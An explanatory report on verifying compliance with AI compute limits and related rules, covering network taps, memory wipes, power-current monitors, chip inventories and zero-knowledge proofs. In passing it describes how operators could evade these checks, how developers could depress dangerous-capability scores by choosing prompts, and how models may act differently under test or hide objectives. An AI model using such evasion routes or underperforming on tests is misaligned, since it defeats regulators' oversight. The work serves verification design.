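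Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States proposed such a system in 1988, in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes a prototype from the early 1990s with a single custom-made circuit board. Researchers from a Russian institute took part in the study. According to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*, American teams also used CIVET to verify warheads and their components in exercises.

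Sandia National Laboratories, also in the United States, developed another system, TRIS, between 1999 and 2001. It compares an object's gamma radiation with a stored template from a known warhead. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) points out that TRIS needs only 16 numbers for this comparison.

Even this simple device was hard to secure. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* lists weaknesses in the first version, including a measuring component outside the protected enclosure and a logic chip containing data that software could not authenticate. Sandia completed a second version in 2011. In *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*, Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024) describe a third version, in which one half handles all the secrets and the other lets only harmless messages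 through. In *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information*, Padilla calls building an electronic barrier that inspectors can authenticate the central problem.

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston apply the idea of a zero-knowledge proof to physical objects. Their method compares warheads without measuring anything secret. Glaser (2015) explains the steps in a talk.

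1. The owner provides a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, along with the item to be tested. In secret, it preloads two sets of neutron detectors with the "negative" of the reference warhead's image. If the warhead would add 1,200 counts at some point, for example, the owner preloads 3,800 there.
2. The inspector chooses at random which set goes with which item.
3. Neutrons pass through both items. If the items match, every detector ends up at 5,000 counts, apart from random noise.

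An owner with a fake could preload one set to match it, but half the time the inspector would pair that set with the genuine warhead and see a mismatch. The inspector therefore has a 50% chance of catching the owner in one round and a more than 95% chance in five. An honest owner reveals nothing, because the inspector sees the same number everywhere.

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, describes a protocol meant to rely as little as possible on information barriers, which are hard to certify and authenticate. But GlobalSpec reports the objection that the inspector can't examine the preloading or the detectors. The random choice exposes an owner who prepares two different sets, but it would not expose detectors rigged to show 5,000 every time.

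A regulator can't copy the test directly, because it wants to know the size of a training run, not whether the run matches another one. The regulator also can't rely on a device as simple as TRIS, which compares 16 numbers, because auditing our developer might require rerunning part of a model with 600 billion parameters.

### Processors that check each other

Cankaya concludes from the nuclear work that rival states should stop trying to build complex chips they both trust. In the proposed system, each side trusts only its own processors, and the parts both must trust are simple optical components.

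Devices on the data centre's network cables send the verifier hashes of the traffic, while the prover keeps the traffic itself. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random to be checked in a sealed auditing environment inside the prover's data centre, so the data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. Shavit's sealed room needed computers that both sides trusted, whereas Cankaya's contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters come from different suppliers, run different software and might fit together in three server racks.

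1. The verifier sends the chosen hashes over a one-way optical link. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end has no laser. The prover monitors the fibre for any light travelling back.
2. The prover supplies the data behind the hashes, and optical splitters give every cluster the same copy.
3. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reruns the calculation and decides whether it followed the rules.
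4. The clusters compare their answers. If they disagree, no answer leaves the room.
5. If they agree, the answer passes through a gateway that belongs to the prover. The gateway turns the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends answers in batches or at random times. This removes any message that the verifier's cluster might have hidden in the light or the timing.
6. Another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's cluster, which confirms that the gateway hasn't changed the answer.

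A basic splitter is just two glass fibres fused together, so inspectors can examine it under a microscope. They could also remove any component without warning and take it to a laboratory.

The clusters need fast AI chips to rerun the calculations, but neither side can fully trust those chips. Cankaya therefore gives each side a small, simple processor that controls them. This processor sends the chips the inputs but not the result the prover claimed, then compares their output with that result itself. A compromised chip can't fake a match because it never receives the claimed result.

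For our developer, the clusters could replay selected training steps and count their operations. Cankaya doubts a compute total would be enough to catch secret AI development, and designed the system to identify every separate piece of work the chips do. The rules the clusters apply can change later without new hardware.

The verifier's cluster handles the prover's secrets and can leak one bit per check to the verifier. It deliberately gives a wrong answer to send a 1 and works normally to send a 0. A wrong answer makes the clusters disagree, which blocks the output, so the verifier can read the bit from whether an answer comes out.

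Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree on a maximum rate of faults. If they allow three faults in 1,000 checks, there are about 167 million possible patterns of faults, so the cluster can send at most about 27 bits. Our developer's weights take up almost 10 trillion bits at 16 bits each, so nobody could steal the model this way. But 27 bits could answer several yes-or-no questions about it, and Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter.

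The prover can abuse the same rule by making its own cluster disagree whenever an answer would expose a violation, so a missing answer can't count as a pass. Cankaya's system treats every disagreement as grounds for investigation, but the investigators would again have to tell cheating from hardware errors.

The clusters also have to fail independently. If one flaw affected all of them, they could all give the same false answer. Both sides still need guards, cameras and inspections to make sure nobody replaces a component or runs an extra cable. Cankaya suggests that the prover require inspection teams whose members have different backgrounds and watch one another.

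The system exists only as a working draft, although Cankaya believes it needs no new kinds of chip and could be deployed in weeks or months once ready. The open problems include how to install and power the equipment without creating a new way to leak secrets. The auditing environment can examine only traffic that the network devices recorded, so the audit depends on the prover having no other way to get results out of the data centre.

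## How can a developer show that it ran nothing else?

A developer can prove that one run used less than 10^26 operations without proving that it stayed below that limit across every machine it could have used, including any it never mentioned. The proof leaves this gap because a list of figures can't show that the list is complete. Cryptocurrency exchanges' proofs of reserves have the same gap, because a company may owe money to a bank that isn't in its tree of liabilities.

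Baker and colleagues divide the problem into two tasks. The verifier has to account for everything that known data centres did and establish that there are no other large data centres. Neither task makes sense until the rule defines which runs count together.

### Two runs that each pass

Suppose a developer trains two models with 6 × 10^25 operations each and correctly proves that each run stayed below 10^26. Together the runs used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and whether that breaks the rule depends on how the two runs are related.

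If the models are unrelated, the developer has complied with a limit per model but not with a cap on its total computing. If the second run started from the finished weights of the first, or the developer merged the two sets of weights, the resulting model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. If the first model only generated training data for the second, whether the first run's operations count toward the second model depends on how the rule treats synthetic data and teacher models.

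A regulator that receives two yes answers can't tell whether the second run started from random weights or continued training the first model. Each proof would therefore have to cover the run's history. The compute count would start at zero for a run from random weights, and at the earlier model's total for a run that continues from one. The developer would commit to the starting weights, the final weights and the new total, so that the next proof could build on them. Shavit's requirement that new runs generate their starting weights from a short seed would keep the developer from passing off an earlier model as a fresh start.

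Petrie and colleagues propose sealed guarantee processors that could enforce such a rule directly by blocking any operation that took a training run over the limit, including one that merged or continued earlier results.

However, adding the totals can count some training twice. Suppose a base model took 4 × 10^25 operations, and the developer then trained two copies of it separately with 2 × 10^25 each, so that each copy has a total of 6 × 10^25. If the developer merges them, addition gives 1.2 × 10^26, which counts the base model twice. The true total is 8 × 10^25, which is within the limit. Two unrelated models with the same totals would exceed the limit when merged. The proof therefore has to list the runs behind each model and count each run once.

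Regulators can't rely on the size of a job to find the runs that matter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the number of chips in a job as a poor way to recognise large training runs under agreements between states, because there is effectively only one customer, which can split a large job into small ones that look harmless.

### Adding up across cloud companies

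A developer may also spread its work over several companies' chips. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), cloud companies probably already have enough data to tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing it uses. But each company sees only the work done on its own chips, and neither the companies nor the developer would want to publish the figures.

The Pedersen commitments described earlier could combine them privately. Suppose the developer used 3, 2 and 4 × 10^25 operations at three companies.

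1. Each company commits to its figure, signs the commitment and sends it to the regulator. It gives the developer the random number it used.
2. The regulator multiplies the three commitments, which gives a commitment to 9 × 10^25.
3. The developer knows all the figures and random numbers, so it can make a range proof that the total is below 10^26.

The regulator learns neither the figures nor their sum. If the figures had been 5, 3 and 4 × 10^25, the developer could not have produced the proof.

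Cloud companies that did no business with the developer could send the regulator commitments to the value zero. The regulator then wouldn't learn which companies the developer used, but it would notice if any company's commitment was missing. Whether the total was complete would depend on the regulator's list of cloud companies instead of the developer's.

This only works if the companies know who their customers are. *Governing Through the Cloud* puts identity checks first among the tasks for cloud companies, at least for customers who want enough hardware to train a frontier model.

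### Counting chips and their hours

An inventory of a developer's own chips can sometimes be enough evidence. Suppose the developer has 16,000 chips, each with a theoretical peak of 1,000 trillion operations a second, and the regulator is sure that the developer has no others. Even at full speed, the chips would need 72 days to perform 10^26 operations, so the regulator needs no evidence about what they were doing before then.

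After 72 days, the regulator has to account for how the chips spent their time. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the hours the chips were active with the hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × share of the peak achieved)

A run of 3.8 × 10^25 operations on these chips takes 69 days, or about 26.5 million chip-hours, if they achieve 40% of their peak. If the regulator instead assumes 50%, which is common in training, the formula gives only 21 million chip-hours. A developer that ran nothing else would then appear to have a fifth of its chip time unaccounted for, enough for another 10^25 operations.

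A lower assumed share would clear the honest developer, but it would also let a more efficient one hide work. The share achieved in practice ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software. Baker and colleagues suggest modelling what each cluster could achieve, and perhaps helping inefficient developers reach it. The regulator also has to check that the developer hasn't overstated how much computing its declared work needed.

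To keep the inventory accurate, inspectors would follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Chips that companies bought before the scheme began would be harder to trace. Baker and colleagues consider a list of chips less sensitive than a record of their use, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

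### Hashing the traffic

Network taps could give the regulator evidence of what went in and out of a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues give a detailed design in which the taps send the regulator only hashes, while the developer keeps the data for later checks. A tap would sit on every link between the data centre and the outside world. If the developer has misreported 0.1% of the records, checking 3,200 records at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

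The device also rewrites unused parts of the network messages and evens out their timing, because an operator could hide information in either. It is meant to keep the results of a secret job from leaving the data centre unnoticed, but it can't stop anyone from running the job there.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed this device but not built it. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Much of the technology already exists. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the German stock exchange uses taps based on programmable chips, and that such taps can handle links of 800 gigabits a second or more. It is still uncertain what covert work would remain possible under different placements of the taps.

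Storage adds to the cost, because the developer has to keep the original traffic for as long as the regulator may ask for it. Chat services often send each token in its own message with about 200 bytes of packaging, so a trillion tokens would take about 200 terabytes. Cankaya aims for the whole verification system to cost less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%.

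The engineering firm Amodo Design has measured how fast different kinds of hardware can hash traffic. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* presents the method as one part of a system that would also need memory wipes, reruns of selected work and protection against hidden channels. In a later update, Cankaya said the working draft described above was outdated because zero-knowledge proofs looked closer to practical use than expected and less invasive ways of collecting evidence seemed promising.

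### Wiping the memory

Shavit's snapshots would show what a chip's memory contained at random moments. A memory wipe would instead ensure that nothing from earlier work remains, so the operator couldn't build up a secret model over weeks inside a monitored machine.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* explains how an operator can prove that it has wiped its memory to someone who doesn't trust its hardware. The verifier sends enough random numbers to fill the memory and later asks for them back. Random numbers can't be compressed, so an operator that kept other data would have no room for some of them. The verifier learns nothing about the earlier contents. It must also make sure the operator isn't storing the numbers on another machine.

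Amodo Design wants a wipe to take minutes. A participant in the online debate about inference proofs reported that wiping one rack in an initial test took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, but was not certain of having read the results correctly. That much space could hold 13 of our developer's 7.2-terabyte checkpoints. Another participant read the results as showing that a wipe would take about 43 minutes if the operator moved all solid-state drives out of the rack.

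### Measuring the current

A verifier can also learn something about a chip's work by measuring its power supply, which doesn't require access to the chip's software. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) fitted a coil to the supply of one Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was training a model, running a model or idle.

In earlier studies, software learned from labelled examples to recognise training. In two studies from 2026 that Kimpson cites, it did so with 97% and 98% accuracy, but detection fell to between 43% and 88% for some disguises it hadn't seen. Kimpson's monitor instead learned only what the declared work looked like, which was inference and idle time, and flagged everything else.

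The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously on recordings in which short periods of training alternated with inference, it detected all 188 training periods, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. But if every chip in a cluster of 16,000 produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, the regulator would get about 1,800 an hour. Kimpson also used a small, 168-million-parameter model on a single chip, and didn't test an operator that adjusts its disguise to the monitor.

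The monitor's accuracy depends on the recordings it learns from and those used to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson left idle time out of both sets, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, a mistake a regulator would quickly notice. When only the first set left out idle time, the monitor missed all 188 periods of training and raised no alarm on declared work.

A regulator can expose such a blind monitor by deliberately running training and checking whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of this training, while the blind one flagged 0.17%. An operator can also blind the monitor by secretly training a model during the initial recording, and in some cases the regulator's test won't reveal this blinding. The regulator would therefore want independent evidence of what the chip was doing during the recording.

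The result is most useful for a data centre that claims to do no training at all. If a developer declares a training run, the monitor has to distinguish that run from other training, and Kimpson didn't test whether it can.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues combine these kinds of evidence with others that need no new technology. They describe six layers and argue that a full version of each could verify compliance by itself.

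| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | The verifier may not trust the suppliers, and flawed chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips, compared with the declared work | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar measurements, combined with reruns of declared work | Measurements are imprecise, and the reruns probably need separate trusted computers |
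| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Accomplices may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Information from spying, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries can't easily check it |

The layers that rely on people could start soonest. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. The technical reports list 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and these counts leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers by having employees regularly visit a building secured by the verifier, so the developer can't tell who has reported something. These layers would weaken if AI took over more of the work.

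As of July 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that operators could get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until researchers made substantial progress. Putting sensors or taps on every chip would also require making and installing millions of devices.

Several layers of checks help only if they cover the same gap, because a developer that wants to cheat will choose the easiest way. If the regulator has a 99% chance of detecting secret work in known data centres but only a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre, its chance of catching a careful cheat is about 30%.

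Small violations can also add up. If each search reliably detects only violations of 10^26 operations or more, a developer could use 6 × 10^25 operations in known data centres and another 6 × 10^25 elsewhere. The total would be 1.2 × 10^26, but neither search would reliably detect its share. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each search, to 5 × 10^25. Both violations would then be large enough to detect, but the regulator would need more precise measurements.

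### Allowing inference but not training

A developer that trains in one data centre and serves customers from ten others would rather not have every customer request examined. In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose a test that could show, without revealing a data centre's work, that the centre isn't training a frontier model. They call a data centre's work compartmentalised if it consists of separate jobs, each with limited input, output and computing.

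The operator first commits to a fixed model and the program that runs it. Every output must be reproducible from that model, a small amount of input and a limited number of operations. Inference meets this requirement because one customer's request doesn't depend on another's, but training does not because each step starts from the weights that the previous steps produced.

In the running example, a request with a million tokens needs about 2 megabytes of input. By the usual rule of two operations per parameter per token, the developer's model would need about 1.2 × 10^18 operations to process it. The whole training run took 60 million times as many, so it can't pass as a single job.

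If the developer tried to divide the run into small jobs, each job would have to receive the current weights and the optimiser's averages, which take up 7.2 terabytes, 3.6 million times as much as the request. In an online summary, one author makes a similar comparison and acknowledges that various tricks could shrink the data, but considers the gap very large.

The main uncertainty is whether someone could invent a training method that fits within the limits. Reuter and colleagues argue that even specially designed methods could not fit, but researchers have done little work on training large models over extremely slow connections. Ordinary training clusters have fast networks, so developers have had little reason to try.

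Reinforcement learning is a particular concern because limits that stop pre-training might slow it much less, especially if the operator has other machines that the check doesn't cover. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that much of reinforcement learning is inference, as the model makes attempts and receives scores, and that it needs relatively little communication.

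The limits are also hard to set because legitimate inference varies so much. A service that generates video sends out far more data than one that writes text, so a limit loose enough for video might make training easier to hide. The operator will also sometimes want to install new models, and someone has to check that these came from permitted training.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* builds on the idea. Its design divides a data centre into small groups of chips, limits the speed of each group's connection, and sends each customer request to a random group. The random routing is meant to make it harder for the groups to cooperate on training. The design doesn't examine traffic or repeat any calculations. The regulator would need to check the cables and the devices that enforce the limits, but not the data.

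If the approach works, a compute limit would be much easier to check. The regulator could rule out large training runs at the ten data centres that serve customers and count operations only at the one that trains models.

### Chips nobody has registered

These measurements apply only to machines the regulator already knows about, so they can't show how many others exist. Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared machines outside the scope of their design.

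*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that they focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations come to require less computing. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer records.

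The best public figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million were in China, and 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

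Knowing who owns the chips doesn't necessarily reveal where they are. Epoch AI identified the data centres that house them for only 15% of the chips. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies or inspectors with legal powers would probably find more.

Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they would pass 10^26 operations in about 290 days.

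New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory those chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if states tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only at the start of an agreement.

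Even a successful agreement would probably leave some computing capacity unmonitored. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that states might keep this share as low as 0.1% of the world's total, at the optimistic end of its range. If that share were 20,200 of the chips in Epoch AI's count, running at the same speed as above, they could together perform 10^26 operations in less than five months.

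## Which compliance claims can be proved privately?

A developer may want to prove that it has followed rules besides a compute limit. A regulator may also ask whether a model passed a safety test, whether the training data left out certain material, or whether thieves could copy the weights. These three questions help show how far a private proof can go.

1. Can the developer state the claim as an exact computation? "The run used fewer than 10^26 operations" is one, once the rule defines which operations count. "The model is well designed" is not.
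2. Is there an anchor for the inputs, so that the regulator doesn't have to take the developer's figures on trust?
3. Does the claim extend to computing that the developer has not declared? If so, the developer also needs evidence that nothing is missing.

Our developer's declared run of 7.2 × 10^25 operations does well on all three. The count is an exact computation, a network record or a TEE can anchor it, and other computing doesn't matter because the claim concerns a single run. If the developer instead claims that the whole company stayed below 10^26 operations, the arithmetic hardly changes, but the claim depends on chips that may be unregistered.

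| Claim | Exact computation? | Anchor for the inputs | Undeclared computing? | Best method | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A declared run stayed below 10^26 operations | Yes | Network record, or training inside a TEE | No | Counting program in a TEE, or sampled zero-knowledge proofs | TEE hardware on sale, counting program still to be written; sampled proofs are a design |
| A company's total stayed below 10^26 | Yes, once the rule defines which runs count | Cloud companies' signed figures, chip records | Yes | Combined commitments plus inspections | The sum is easy; finding hidden chips is unsolved |
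| A company owns a stated number of chips, or a chip is in a stated country | Yes, though location is approximate | Factory records; reply times | For the number only | Chip registry; timed, signed replies | Needs engineering but little new research |
| A given test produced a given score | Yes, if a program marks the answers | Hashes of the weights and the test | No | Test inside a TEE | Working prototypes |
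| The deployed model is the tested one | Yes | Signed record or proof for each reply | Only if the claim covers every copy in use | TEE-signed replies, or proofs of random replies | Working prototypes |
| Training left out a listed dataset | For exact copies | Record of all data read in training | Yes, if other models contributed | Training inside a TEE | Prototype tested on small models |
| No reinforcement learning took place | Only with an agreed definition | Record of every change to the weights and the source of all data | Yes | Linked proofs from random weights to the released model | Design only |
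| A data centre ran only inference | Yes, as limits on each job | Network devices, power sensors | Not beyond that site | Limits on input, output and computing | Designs and small tests |
| Security controls were in place | For settings, not for people's conduct | TEE reports, inspectors | Yes, wherever copies of the weights exist | Ordinary audit plus attestation | Audits available now |
| The model is safe | No | None | Yes | Human judgement of the evidence | No private proof |

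Proving that something happened is usually easier than proving that it never happened. One record can show that a test took place, but showing that no reinforcement learning took place requires a record of everything that shaped the weights.

Even a complete record may not settle whether a developer used reinforcement learning. Suppose the model writes ten million answers, a grading program picks the best million, and the developer trains the model on those. Many researchers would call this a simple form of reinforcement learning, but each training step is identical to ordinary training on text. A proof that covers only the training steps would pass, so the rule would also have to cover where the text came from. Peigné and colleagues want their protocol to support claims about how a developer trained its model, but they have not yet extended it to reinforcement learning.

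A proof that a data centre ran only inference also gives limited assurance, because models can gain ability after training by reasoning for longer or trying a problem many times. Ansari suggests that these methods may cut the training needed for a given capability from 10^26 operations to 10^24.

Companies already have something like a private proof for security claims. Anthropic, for example, publishes certificates under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used security standards. An outside auditor examines the company's controls, and customers see the certificate without learning the details. Attestation could add evidence that a particular server keeps the model weights encrypted, but it can't rule out another copy on an engineer's laptop.

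### Why estimates of maturity differ

In April 2026, Ansari rated both TEE attestation and proofs of training as still needing research, a category for plausible methods without working prototypes. His September taxonomy puts methods in that category roughly five to ten years from use. Peigné and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept for training proofs in about three years and custom verification chips in six to ten years.

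A prototype of TEE attestation already existed when Ansari published his first set of ratings. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. It signs records of data preparation, training, fine-tuning, testing and individual replies, and common operations take less than 11% longer with it. But the paper excludes physical attacks, so Ansari's rating is still reasonable for a developer that owns the machine and wants to cheat.

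In September, Ansari estimated that TEEs for inference were two to three years away. He classed zero-knowledge proofs for inference as research because their overhead was orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. FlashProve, which appeared two months later, still has too much overhead to prove every reply, but a regulator that checks a small random sample could probably use such proofs much sooner than Ansari's classification suggests.

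Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic than Ansari about known data centres. They think inspectors, cameras, network and power measurements, chip features and repeated calculations are together technically sufficient to prevent violations there, although Ansari rates several of these components as immature. Their conclusion depends on a low-tech fallback, switching off any chips whose work the inspectors can't verify.

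All such ratings involve judgement. When a second person rated seven of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's September taxonomy, the two raters agreed on five. The second rater gave the other two mechanisms ratings that were one step more cautious.

### Leaving a dataset out

Suppose a rule forbids training on a particular file. The developer can hash every document it used, sort the hashes and commit to the sorted list with a Merkle root. If the list contains 12, 31, 58 and 90, and the forbidden file's hash is 40, the developer can prove that the file isn't in the list by showing that 31 and 58 are next to each other. A zero-knowledge proof can do this without revealing either number, provided it also shows that the list is sorted.

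The list must contain everything the model trained on. Chantasantitam and colleagues address this by having a TEE hash each record as the training program reads it. Programs often read records in random order, so the TEE multiplies the hashes together, which gives the same result in any order. For example, hashes of 3, 5 and 7 always give 105. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only remainders. The TEE hashes each record along with its position in the dataset, so the operator can't secretly rearrange the records.

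This adds little to training time, but it matters more for simpler data processing. In one test, which calculated statistics about a large collection of books, reading and hashing the records from disk made the job take 74% longer. When the whole collection fitted in protected memory, the job took about 0.02% longer.

Excluding an exact file is a narrow guarantee, because a copy with one character changed would pass. A rule could instead exclude any document that shares, say, 50 consecutive words with the forbidden text. Checking for such overlap is still an exact computation. However, *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes experiments in which models reproduced passages word for word even though filters of this kind found no copy in the training data. A developer could therefore prove that it had excluded a passage and still release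 a model that reproduces it.

Excluding a category such as "dangerous" material is harder, because somebody has to decide what belongs in it. For trillions of tokens, the developer has to use a classifier, a program that sorts documents and sometimes makes mistakes. Our developer's 20 trillion tokens might come from 10 billion documents, of which 100,000 explain how to make weapons. A classifier that catches 99% of those leaves 1,000 in the training data. If it also wrongly rejects 0.1% of harmless documents, the developer loses about 10 million of them.

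A zero-knowledge proof can show that the developer ran this classifier on every document and removed everything it flagged. The proof would still be valid if the classifier missed all 1,000 dangerous documents. A developer with a copy of the classifier could also keep more of them by rewording them until they passed.

"Copyrighted" is a worse category for a classifier, because the text often doesn't contain the information needed to answer the legal question. Most recent writing is under copyright, so that question is usually whether the developer had permission or an exception applied. Permission depends on contracts, and exceptions differ between countries.

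A rule could avoid classifiers by requiring developers to use only approved sources. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a system in which an authority, such as a hospital, certifies a dataset. The model's provider then attaches a proof to each reply showing that the reply came from a model trained on that dataset, without revealing the data or the weights. The authority vouches for the data, much as a government vouches for a date of birth by signing it. But the proof doesn't rule out that the model was also trained on other data.

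The developer may also have processed the data before training. Existing pipelines can't fully verify the step from raw material to finished training data, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025). For example, some cameras sign the photographs they take, but cropping a photograph makes the signature invalid. A TEE that signs a record of each processing step, as in the system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, would fill part of this gap.

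A forbidden file can also influence a model through synthetic data. If our developer trained on synthetic data from another model that had trained on the file, the file would not appear in the developer's own list of documents. The proof would also have to cover the other model's training data, which may belong to another company.

When no training record exists, a regulator has to look for traces of the training data in the finished model. One statistical test checks the tokens in a text to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities are fairly high, the model was probably trained on the text. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* shows how a provider could prove the test's result in zero knowledge, hiding both the weights and the score. The proof confirms that the provider calculated the score correctly, but the result is still a statistical guess.

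A negative result is especially weak evidence, because the test may have missed a text the model was trained on. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) introduces a test designed to show that a whole dataset was absent, and the test worked on every dataset and model in the experiments. It requires only the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens, so a developer could use it without keeping a training record. But this test is also statistical, and it applies to whole datasets rather than single files.

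### Proving a test score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) describes how to prove a model's evaluation score while keeping its weights secret.

1. The developer runs the model on every test question and proves that weights with a certain hash produced each answer.
2. Another proof checks all of these proofs and calculates the score, so the verifier sees only the score and the hash.
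3. After release, a user who doubts a reply can ask the developer to prove that weights with the same hash produced it.

The last step matters because a score alone shows only that a model with that score exists, and the developer could serve customers a cheaper one. The developer doesn't need to prove every reply, since users can choose which ones to challenge after receiving them.

In 2024, a single zero-knowledge proof took 46 minutes for a language model with only 250,000 parameters. FlashProve has made zero-knowledge proofs realistic for much larger models. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can support the same claim with far less computing.

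A correct score may still come from an inadequate test. Suppose a face-recognition model gets 950 of 1,000 faces right. It might be right for 98% of the 900 faces from one group but only 68% of the 100 from another. A proof that the model scored 95% would be valid but would hide this gap. South and colleagues acknowledge that an attested score is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

The developer can also influence the score through the instructions it gives the model. In a test of dangerous abilities, a developer wants a low score. It could try 20 sets of instructions in private and find that the model solves between 5% and 40% of the tasks, depending on the set. If it then reruns the test inside a TEE with the lowest-scoring set, it gets a genuine signed record of a 5% score. To prevent this, the regulator would have to choose the instructions or let an independent tester look for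 the most effective ones.

A model may behave differently during a test than in real use. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, compare the difficulty of checking AI models with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software recognised laboratory tests and reduced the engine's emissions only during them. A cryptographic proof of the laboratory readings would have been correct, even though the cars emitted more on the road. Some language models can also tell tests from real use, according to research that Seth and Sankarapu (2026) cite in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*.

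Even the claim that the deployed model is the tested one needs a precise definition. The system that Schnabl and colleagues used to test a compressed model can also attest that the compressed weights came from the full model. A developer could then deploy the full model based on the compressed model's score, but the regulator would have to accept that the two behave alike.

The same weights can also be far more capable when given web access, long-term memory and permission to run programs. Ansari argues that an agent's capability lies as much in this surrounding software as in the model. A hash of the weights doesn't cover the software, so the signed record would have to include it too.

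### "The model is safe"

There is no agreed way to compute whether a model is safe. A regulator could define "safe" as passing a list of tests, and a developer could prove that its model passed them. But the proof would show only that the model passed the tests, and people could still disagree about whether passing them makes a model safe.

Tests can put an upper bound on how often a model fails. If the model handles 1,000 randomly chosen requests without a failure, the regulator can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of similar requests. For a service with 100 million requests a day, that rate still allows nearly 300,000 failures a day. The calculation doesn't apply to unusual requests from people who are trying to make the model fail.

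According to Seth and Sankarapu, behavioural tests can show that a model has some ability or measure its bias, but they cannot show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that concealed one throughout the test would leave the same record as a model that had none.

Looking inside the model may help detect deceptive replies. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment with linear probes, which are simple statistical tests on the numbers a model calculates while producing a reply. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Outside testers usually can't run these probes because doing so requires access to the model's weights or internal calculations.

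A TEE could run a regulator's probe on a secret model and release only the result. That result would be only as reliable as the probe, just as a proof about dangerous documents is only as reliable as its classifier. A probe that wrongly flags 1% of honest replies would raise 10,000 false alarms per million. A probe that works on known examples of deception may also miss kinds nobody has thought of. Seth and Sankarapu don't consider such methods mature enough to settle the question alone.

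### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, its regulator for these models, on request. The documentation must include figures such as the number of parameters, the computing used for training and the energy consumed. A developer could prove that such a figure matches its training record, but a proof that keeps the figure secret would not meet this requirement, because the AI Office is entitled to the figure itself.

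Much of the remaining documentation consists of explanations. Developers must describe their main design choices and the reasons for them, how they obtained and selected their data, and how they looked for unsuitable sources. A hash can show that a developer hasn't rewritten its explanation since a certain date, but a person has to read the explanation to decide whether it makes sense.

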